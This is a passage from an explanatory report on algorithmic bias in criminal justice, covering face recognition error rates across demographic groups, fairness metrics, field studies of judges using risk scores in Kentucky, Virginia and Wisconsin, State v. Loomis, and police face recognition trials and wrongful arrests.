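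The formula assumes that the software searches a gallery by making N separate comparisons. Some one-to-many algorithms work differently, and their false positive rates stay roughly constant as the gallery grows. The formula also assumes that false matches occur independently. If a blurred photo looks a little like hundreds of people, false matches will cluster in a few searches, and fewer searches will contain one than the formula predicts.

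The least realistic assumption is that f is the same for every pair. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairs of strangers of the same age, sex and race had a false match rate about 100 times that of random pairs. If the rate for random pairs is 1 in a million, it could therefore be about 1 in 10,000 for these more similar pairs.

The make-up of the gallery affects each group's risk. In another of Grother's examples, a gallery contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from a second. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second and zero between them. For a search for someone who is not in the gallery, the approximation gives a 20% chance of a false match if the person is from the first group (20,000 × 0.00001) and 0.8% if they are from the second. If police search for 1,000 such people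 from each group, they can expect 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, even though the second group makes up four-fifths of the gallery.

### Where the gaps come from

Of the causes researchers have proposed for false negatives, poor exposure has the best support. A camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin loses detail that the software needs. In NIST's 2019 study, people from Africa had more false negatives in hurried border photos, while Black people had the fewest in mugshots. Mugshot photographers follow standards that NIST began developing for the FBI in the late 1990s, with both dark and light skin in mind. When NIST compared good immigration portraits with one another, false negatives were so rare that it could hardly measure the differences between groups.

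The gap in false positives was large even in the good portraits, so better photos do not remove it. Very poor images can add to the problem. Grother shows that shrinking a face image to 32 by 24 pixels can give two strangers a high similarity score.

NIST attributes most false positives to a real resemblance between faces. Its tests confirm that false matches occur mainly within groups. For Innovatrics's 2023 algorithm, the false match rate for two men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana and 1 in 24,000 if both were born in Poland. If one was born in each country, it was at most 1 in a million. The scores depend on which facial differences the network has learned to detect, so the higher rate for Ghanaians does not mean that they look more alike than Poles in any absolute sense.

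Representation bias may explain part of the gap, since a network trained on few Ghanaian faces has little chance to learn to tell them apart. The main evidence is that several Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. In 2011, researchers had noticed a similar link with the developer's location. But location is only a stand-in for training data, which companies rarely disclose, and NIST did not train any algorithms. Training the same network on different mixtures of faces and comparing the results would be a stronger test.

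Using one threshold for everyone turns differences in scores into differences in errors. The choice of threshold matters a lot. Cognitec's software had a 9.5-point gap between Black women and Black men at a threshold of 0.8 and no measurable gap in false positives at 0.9. A separate threshold for each group could equalise false match rates, but the system would need a record or an estimate of each person's group, and the estimates could be biased too. Grother and colleagues rejected thresholds for individual users, preferring better training data, higher thresholds for everyone, or combined face and iris scans.

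These causes overlap, because training data affect which faces the network scores as similar, and the threshold determines whether that similarity produces an error. The commercial incentive also matters. Grother and colleagues observed in 2019 that developers who enter NIST's tests mainly want to reduce false negatives overall, which they can do without fixing unequal false matches.

### Reducing the gaps to one number

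A buyer comparing dozens of algorithms may want a single figure for fairness. Both measures that Howard and colleagues found hard to interpret use a weight α, between 0 and 1, to set how much false matches count relative to false non-matches.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses differences:

FDR = 1 − [α × (largest gap in false match rate) + (1 − α) × (largest gap in false non-match rate)]

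A score of 1 means perfect equality. NIST's Inequity Rate uses ratios, and its best possible score is also 1, but higher values are worse:

IR = (highest ÷ lowest false match rate)^α × (highest ÷ lowest false non-match rate)^(1 − α)

In the earlier example, two groups had false match rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If their false non-match rates are 1% and 2% and α is 0.5, the FDR is 0.995, which looks almost perfect although the second group gets 100 times as many false matches. The IR is 14, which reflects the disparity but has no upper limit to compare it with. If the first group had no false matches, the IR formula would divide by zero, which Howard (2022) points out can easily happen in practice.

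Howard and colleagues argue that a usable measure should reflect both kinds of error sensibly, have recognisable reference points and still work when a group has no errors. They propose one based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient divides the average difference between groups' error rates by their average rate, with a correction for the small number of groups. It runs from 0, when all rates are equal, to 1, when one group has all the errors. In the example, the coefficient is 0.98 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches, so the weighted average is 0.66.

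An algorithm's score on this measure would not change if all its error rates fell to a hundredth of their former level, although far fewer people would suffer errors. Howard and colleagues therefore consider fairness and accuracy together, and discard any algorithm that another one beats on both. NIST lists several measures, including the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a gap between groups is tolerable in any use of biometrics.

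### Why greater accuracy helps more here

The theorems that constrain recidivism scores do not apply when prediction is perfect. Risk scores cannot get close to that because re-arrest depends on events that have not happened yet. Face recognition software judges something that is already a fact, whether two photos show the same person, so better networks and cameras can reduce false matches and false non-matches at the same time. As both error rates approach zero, so do the gaps between groups.

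As long as a system makes errors, unequal base rates can still make its matches less reliable for one group than for another. Suppose a search system finds 99% of the people who are in the gallery and returns a false match in 2.7% of searches for people who aren't, and both rates are the same for every group. These are Cognitec's overall figures at a threshold of 0.8. In one group, half of the people police search for are in the gallery, and in another only 5% are. If each successful search returns only the right person, about 97% of the matches in the first group will be correct, but only 66% of those in the second. The system therefore fails predictive parity by 31 percentage points, even though its error rates are equal.

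If a better algorithm cuts false matches to 0.1% of searches and still finds 99% of the people in the gallery, the figures become 99.9% and 98.1%. The gap is now less than 2 points, even though the base rates are as unequal as before. No known improvement to COMPAS could have a comparable effect.

Greater overall accuracy closes the gaps between groups only if accuracy improves for every group. The Chinese company CloudWalk submitted a highly accurate algorithm in December 2020 that had low false match rates on Chinese faces. But its false match rate for one group of women over 65 was about 1 in 150, more than 200 times the overall target. Identical twins also limit accuracy, because many algorithms still match them to each other however good the photos are.

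## Field studies of judges who use risk scores

In American courts, a judge almost always decides how to use a risk score and is free to ignore it. Economists and statisticians have measured how judges responded to the scores in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin, and found much smaller effects than simulations had led reformers to expect.

### What an algorithm might do on its own

The best-known simulation is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on several hundred thousand New York City bail cases, then estimated what would have happened if it had decided whom to detain. "Crime" in the study mainly meant missing a court date, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The model could have reduced crime by nearly a quarter with the same number of people in jail, or reduced detention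 by around 40% with no more crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities in detention.

The researchers first dealt with the selective labels problem by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption would be wrong if judges had noticed warning signs missing from the file, so the researchers added a test that didn't depend on it. The test relied on the fact that cases reached New York judges more or less at random, and that some judges were much more lenient than others.

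Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct is on record, so they don't have to guess any outcomes. They remove the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest, as if those 10 had been detained, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge.

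The algorithm did choose better, but this test covers only extra detentions. It cannot measure what would happen if an algorithm released people whom even lenient judges detain, so the estimate of 40% less detention depends more heavily on the first assumption.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

When a judge sets money bail, the defendant must put up money to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

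Kentucky has given defendants risk scores since 1976. The version it introduced in March 2011 added up points for 12 facts, such as 7 for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw only the category. From June 2011, a new law made the score a mandatory part of the bail decision and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, though judges could reject that recommendation.

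Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, studied the law's effects using more than a million Kentucky cases. In a later policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the reform. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of these defendants. Some judges did so for over 70%, and others almost never did.

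With so many cases, chance is a smaller worry than other changes that happened around the same time. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after June 2011, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used their cases to measure what else was changing. Compared with them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, an increase of about 50%. Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law, and found a similar increase.

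Judges already had the risk categories, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that if a judge released someone who then committed a crime, the recommendation let the judge share the blame with the legislature that had recommended release.

However, some judges may have ignored the categories until the law required them to use them. Albright (2025) estimates that judges were already using the categories in about 80% of cases, and attributes an increase of 30% to 40% near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. People charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors provide another check, since they were obviously low-risk. They also became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.

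These results are compatible with the small change in releases that Stevenson found, because many people who avoided money bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway.

Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Albright found that this was mainly because judges with more Black defendants responded less to it. Stevenson likewise found that differences between regions explained the law's apparent effect on racial disparities in detention. A statewide rule can therefore widen a racial gap even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. The abstract of Albright's 2025 version no longer mentions the racial result, so that result is less secure than the main finding.

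### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and would normally go to jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter to probation or shorter sentences. If a person scored below the cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

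Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first checked whether the recommendation affected sentences. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the study, based on 9,404 people, estimates that their sentences were 1.75 months longer (95% interval: 0.2 to 3.3 months), compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

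Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes among people eligible for scoring with changes among other convicted people. They used about 64,600 cases from two years before the reform and two years after. The intervals in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share jailed or imprisoned | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 points |
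| Sentence length | +4% | −0.3% to +9% |
| Share with a new felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 points |

The score thus shifted punishment from some people to others without reducing the total. According to the 2019 estimates, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of people with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to sentence more harshly, although the state had meant the score only to encourage leniency.

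A separate study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions may look more favourable. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), the tool's recommendations made low-risk people 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes and 11% more likely for fraud. The tool, called "AI" in the headline, was a checklist of points. Both studies' results can be true, because the Tulane figures cover only people scored as low-risk.

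Judges followed just 44% of the recommendations for diversion, and they consistently departed from the score in how they treated young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous terms of incarceration, but many judges consider young people less to blame for their crimes. Among people with similar scores and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter. The reform still made people under 23 about 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older people. If judges had fully complied with the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

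The score was also a weak predictor. When one person was later convicted of a new felony and another was not, the first had the higher score only 58% of the time. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with many more inputs, including race, and reached 59%. They note that everyone in this group had committed similar low-level offences, which makes them hard to tell apart.

The risk score used previous incarceration and employment but not race. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac still found no evidence that the reform widened racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out that it increased Black defendants' sentences by up to 12% relative to those of white defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the recommendations.

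Judges also added to the disparity. When the same judge sentenced people with the same score and guideline sentence, Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer (95% interval: 6% to 19%). This comparison cannot rule out every other difference between the cases, but it shows why an audit of the score alone could miss a racial gap in the sentences.

A second Virginia tool, used for sex offenders, had the opposite effect of the one intended. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence, and a low score changed nothing. But after Virginia introduced the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score would help them defend a lenient sentence if the person reoffended, which fits Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

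### The Dane County experiment

Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. They chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a written promise to return to court.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported the first results, from 1,891 cases. Seeing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did next, and the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It also had little effect on racial differences. Weak evidence suggested that it made judges more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

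A score could help judges choose the right people for cash bail without changing how many get it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tests this even though it is unknown how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. In an invented example of the method, 70 of 100 defendants whose judge sees no score get a signature bond, and 60 of those stay out of trouble. Of 100 defendants whose judge sees the score, 75 get a signature bond, and 62 of those stay out of trouble.

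X is the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Random assignment makes X about the same in both groups. The judge without the score imposes needless cash bail on X − 60 people, and the judge with the score on X − 62. The score therefore prevents two needless bails, whatever X is, but it also leads to three more wrong releases (13 instead of 10), so total mistakes rise by one.

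In the real data, the recommendations did not detectably improve judges' decisions. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if judges had been required to follow the recommendations. No defendants were assigned to such a system, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results. Decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than those judges made with or without it, and would have led to needless cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

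The trial has the strongest design of the field studies, but it covers one county and one tool. Later researchers have reused its data. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) looks for a revised scoring rule that might produce better results while staying as transparent as the original. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) redistributes the Dane County cases among simulated judges with different biases to examine how those biases and a trial's design affect the trial's estimates. A result from one group of judges may not hold for judges who see scores more often or trust them less.

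### Why the predicted gains did not appear

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated an algorithm that decided every case, but judges in the field studies could overrule the recommendations they received. When judges reject more than half of the recommendations, as they did in Virginia, much of the predicted change cannot happen.

Judges also pursue goals that the simulation leaves out. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old because of his age and he reoffends. In a simulation, this counts as a failure of prediction, even though the judge may have known the risk. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research probably overestimated how badly judges predict. Their argument is stronger for sentencing, where blame legitimately matters, than for bail in New York, but they expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers in both settings.

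Career concerns also affect judges' decisions. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone dangerous, but they rarely hear about harmless people kept in jail. Kentucky elects its judges, while governors who supported reform appointed New Jersey's. Jail populations in New Jersey fell steeply after the state adopted a risk tool, but the tool was part of a much larger bail reform and may explain little of the decline.

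Finally, the algorithms differ. Kleinberg and colleagues used a complex model and a varied group of defendants, so they had more room than Virginia did to separate high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. The Public Safety Assessment performed poorly in Dane County, which shows that one algorithm's advantage over judges in one city does not extend to every tool.

Stevenson and Doleac tested one other explanation, that prison made people more likely to reoffend and so cancelled out the benefits of better targeting, but found that incarceration reduced new convictions for up to seven years. In the final version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) reported that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration in Virginia but lengthened sentences for young people.

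### State v. Loomis

The leading court decision on risk scores in sentencing also concerns how far a judge may rely on them. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked his car to a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check a secret formula, that the score described groups and not him, and that it took his sex into account.

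In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence without it. Any report that includes a score must also warn the judge that:

- the company keeps the weights of the factors secret;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
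- some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- users must keep monitoring and updating it as populations change;
- its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The court did not make the company reveal its formula. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, points out that Loomis therefore could not find out whether the score relied on improper factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the constitutional question open for other states.

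The requirement for independent reasons is hard to enforce. A judge influenced by a score can nearly always also cite the defendant's record, on which the score is largely based.

### Where the tools stand now

Albright (2025) cites a 2020 survey that found every US state using a risk tool somewhere in its criminal justice system. In their 2023 appendix, Stevenson and Doleac list 27 states that use the tools at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits them. Judges are still divided over the tools. *Judging Risk*, which includes a survey of Virginia judges, found sharply different attitudes among them, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes similarly mixed opinions in research on pretrial hearings.

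Several governments have changed, or tried to change, how they use risk scores. Kentucky replaced its own checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. The same year, Virginia removed social and economic factors from its score, and Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending. California passed a law in 2018 to replace money bail with a system based partly on risk scores, but voters rejected it in 2020 before it took effect. According to a study that Albright cites, release rates fell by half after US immigration authorities stopped their software from recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

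The federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN, which Congress required in the First Step Act of 2018. It estimates the chance that a prisoner will be arrested again or return to prison after release. Prisoners with low scores can use credits from work and classes to leave earlier, so a score that is too high can keep someone in prison months longer.

In a December 2021 review, the Justice Department's research agency found that PATTERN predicted reoffending reasonably well overall but overestimated the general risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white ones. For violent offences, PATTERN underestimated the risk of some minority groups. Both are calibration failures, and the first is the opposite of the one in Broward County, where low COMPAS grades understated Black defendants' chance of re-arrest. NPR reported in January 2022 that errors had also put about 14,000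 prisoners in the wrong risk category. The department introduced a corrected version that year, but calibration gaps between racial groups remained.

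## Police use of face recognition: trial figures and wrongful arrests

Evidence on police use of face recognition is patchier than evidence from laboratory tests. Testers know in advance which photos show the same person, but police usually learn whether a match is right only when they stop somebody and check, or months later when a suspect produces an alibi. The evidence on police use is mainly totals that forces publish about live scanning, a few inspections, and lawsuits by people police wrongly arrested.

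### One trial, two error rates

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of them and published an independent review in July 2019. They analysed 42 alerts, in which the system flagged a passer-by as a possible match for someone on the watchlist.

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
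| Officers did not believe the alert | 16 |
| Officers believed it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who turned out to be someone else | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was on the watchlist | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Eight of the 42 alerts (19%) proved correct, and journalists reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time. The Metropolitan Police instead divided the number of wrong alerts by the number of faces its cameras had scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand.

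Both figures describe the same trials. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs the first, while a passer-by who wants to know the risk of a false alert needs the second. ProPublica and Northpointe's dispute about COMPAS was much the same, with each side relying on a different measure of error.

The 81% figure may be slightly too high, because it counts as errors the four people whom officers lost track of, and some of them may have been on the list. If all four were, 71% of the alerts were wrong. Of the 22 people police stopped, 64% had been wrongly matched.

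The table also gives a rare measure of how well people catch the software's mistakes. Assuming that officers were right to dismiss 16 alerts, they caught 16 of at least 30 wrong alerts, or roughly half. They identified the other 14 as mistakes after talking to the people in the street and checking their identity.

### Live scanning since the trials

Police have greatly expanded live scanning since then. A consultancy counted 613 deployments and 13.3 million scanned faces in England and Wales between 2015 and September 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). About three-quarters of both came in 2024 and 2025. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using live scanning, according to POST.

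False alerts have also become much rarer. The table compares figures from the Metropolitan Police's annual report for the year to September 2025 with those from a trial in Western Australia from 22 June to 31 October 2026. The trial totals come from Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

| | London | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | 1,380,882 |
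| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of all alerts | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 962 | 122 |

Western Australia's error rate is about twice London's per face scanned, but more than six times London's per alert. The two ratios differ because London's cameras raised an alert for about one face in 1,500, compared with one in 4,700 in Western Australia. London probably had a longer watchlist or put its cameras where more people on the list pass by, and neither has to do with the quality of the software.

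The location of the camera can have the same effect within one trial. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the Australian police used the same cameras and software as in the rest of the trial. They scanned 223,749 faces and got 15 alerts, or about one per 15,000 faces. If wrong alerts were as common per face there as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15 (about 10%) would have been wrong.

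Western Australia Police Force publishes only the per-face rate, 0.00065%, and calls it a sign of high accuracy. It also reports using a cautious threshold to keep false alerts down. Neither force's totals include the misses that such a threshold causes. A force could measure them by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the camera.

In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police tried cameras that staff switched on and monitored remotely while officers waited in the street. The force reported one false alert after scanning almost half a million people. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that outsiders could not check these figures because the force had not released its full evaluation.

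Results by ethnicity are scarce. In London's annual figures, eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten is a small number, but even if half of the people scanned were Black, several times their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about 5% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist may be part of the reason. False matches occur mostly between people of the same demographic group, so a watchlist with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances of being falsely matched.

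Calculating a false positive rate for each ethnic group would require knowing the ethnicity of everyone the cameras scanned. Western Australia's system deletes the data of people who trigger no alert, which protects their privacy but makes it impossible to count how many people in each group were scanned. The force's published results have no ethnic breakdown, and nine errors would be too few to compare several groups anyway.

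Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

### Searches of stored images

Most police face recognition searches in Britain happen after a crime, when staff compare a still from CCTV or a phone with custody photos. In December 2025, the Home Office published laboratory results for the software used in these searches, and police leaders had to explain why they were still using it despite its known racial bias. The APCC (2025), which represents elected police commissioners, acknowledged that in some circumstances the software was more likely to match Black and Asian people wrongly. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v5.5* reported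 that police were confident training and established procedures protect the public from this bias. The Home Office still asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police in England and Wales, to look into the issue.

Earlier in 2025, HMICFRS had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

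Its inspection report, published in November 2026, gave little support to the Home Office's confidence. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, lists the main findings. Officers sometimes relied on possible matches without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and forces were keeping custody photos they should have deleted.

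In the year to 31 March 2026, 74% of the 291,341 searches returned at least one possible match. This is not a success rate, because software that lists the most similar faces will often offer a candidate whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or lead. The two figures probably count different things, since a lead exists only once a trained person has accepted a candidate.

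Neither figure shows how many of the accepted candidates were the right person. Computer Weekly reported that the Scottish review found no record of false positive or false negative rates and no count of the searches' outcomes.

Either image in a face recognition comparison can be of poor quality. The picture from the crime scene is often blurred or taken from above, and custody photos also vary in quality. Police Scotland told Computer Weekly that its biometrics board was overseeing work to improve the quality of custody photos.

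In 2012 the High Court ruled against police keeping custody photos of people who were never convicted. Estimates of how many such photos police still hold unlawfully range from hundreds of thousands to several million. Someone whom police arrested once and released without charge may therefore still wrongly come up as a possible match in a face recognition search years later.

The data regulator's audits also found more problems with searches of stored images than with live scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the weak points of police face recognition included staff training, record-keeping and checks for bias. Live scanning may have had fewer problems because it is a public event with a van, signs and a senior officer's approval, whereas a search of stored images takes place at a desk.

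### From a shop video to a warrant

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a false face match. The case shows that an error can get past several human checks.

1. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A security contractor who had not been there watched the video and gave the police a copy.
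2. In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police took a still from the video and searched a database that included driving licence photos. The candidates included an old licence photo of Williams. The examiner sent it to Detroit in a report with a prominent warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.
3. A Detroit detective placed the photo among five others and showed all six to the security contractor, who picked Williams.
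4. The detective applied for an arrest warrant, citing her choice, and a magistrate approved it. Williams's lawyers later complained that the application had not made clear how little the identification was worth.
5. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him a still from the video, he held it next to his face to show that he was a different man. Prosecutors dropped the case.

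The line-up nearly repeated the computer's test, so it gave little independent confirmation. Suppose a witness has only a vague idea of the culprit and picks the most similar of six faces. An innocent man whom police suspect because of an anonymous tip should look no more like the culprit than the other five do, so his chance of being picked is one in six. His chance is far higher if a computer selected him from millions of people because he looks like the culprit. The contractor's choice was even weaker evidence, since she had seen only the video that the software had searched.

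When the case reached the magistrate, it seemed to rest on two pieces of evidence, a face recognition match and a witness's identification, but both came from the same resemblance. Each person could also assume that someone else was properly checking the evidence, because the examiner had warned the detective, the detective had consulted a witness, and the magistrate had a sworn application. Nobody established where Williams had been on the day of the theft.

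Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted limits on how its police use face recognition. They may not arrest anyone based on a match alone, or go straight from a match to a photo line-up without other evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to review earlier cases in which it had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

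### Other arrests, and a ruling in Kentucky

By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States were publicly known, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In several, evidence that should have cleared the suspect was easy to find.

Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 over the theft of a phone, although he had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video had none. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had picked her photo from a line-up, but had not described the woman involved as pregnant. As Woodruff's case shows, eyewitnesses who saw the culprit can also choose a lookalike, so their identification does not rule out a mistake.

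After a man allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police used face recognition to match an image of him to a photo of a man named Dillon. Dillon was innocent and told them he had been more than 300 miles away. In June 2026 he joined a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which accuses the police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation". McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, also blames police for treating a list of candidates as sufficient grounds for arrest.

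The most important ruling so far came from a federal court in Kentucky on 6 November 2026. Police in Florence had arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing and asked the judge to dismiss the case.

Judge S. Chad Meredith let the wrongful-arrest suit proceed. He held that the Constitution forbids arresting someone solely on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

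At this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so nobody has yet proved what Kilmer did. Meredith also rejected, for now, the detective's claim to qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. Other federal courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling. A rule against uncorroborated matches might not have prevented Williams's arrest, which followed a line-up. The Detroit settlement is stricter about line-ups.

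ID Tech also mentions a lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, over another arrest linked to a match, and a New Jersey bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

Written policies have not prevented these arrests. Osorio's complaint describes a Florence police policy that treats matches only as leads, and the Williams report carried a similar warning. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for a campaign group that wants to ban police use, cites a Washington Post investigation as proof that officers routinely ignore such rules. The newspaper examined 23 departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. Departments that keep detailed records may differ from the rest.

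Police seem to accept matches more readily than judges in the field studies accepted risk scores, which they often overruled. One reason could be that a match gives a detective a name and a photo of someone who looks like the suspect, while a score gives a judge a probability. But the difference may not be real, because the wrong matches that detectives reject lead to no arrest and go unreported. Officers rejected more than a third of the alerts in the London trials, where researchers were watching them.

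### Race and the known cases

Williams, Oliver and Woodruff are Black, as were most of the other people in the early American cases. Campaigners often cite this as proof that the software is racially biased. Laboratory tests partly support that explanation, but at least two other causes could produce the same pattern.

The number of false candidates from a group is roughly proportional to the product of three factors: how often police search for its members, how many of them are in the gallery, and how often the software falsely matches two of them. Suppose police search for Black suspects three times as often as white ones, the gallery has twice as many Black faces as white ones, and the software falsely matches two Black strangers twice as often as two white strangers. Black people would then be false candidates 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 times as often as white people. If the software's false match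 rate were the same for both groups, the ratio would still be 6.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones vary by place. Some evidence exists on each cause. The best recent figures on whom police choose to search for come from South Wales, where officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) summarises data that campaigners obtained and The Guardian reported. In 2025 officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people scanned, 11% of those arrested in the area and about 7% of its population.

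Members of ethnic minorities were about four times as likely as white people to be chosen for a scan relative to population, and about two and a half times as likely relative to arrests. The software did not contribute to this gap, because officers chose whom to scan before using it. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

The gallery of photos that police search varies from place to place. Custody photos over-represent groups with high arrest rates. Michigan's search in the Williams case included driving licence photos, and most adults have a licence. Williams became a candidate because he held a licence, regardless of the racial make-up of the state's arrest records.

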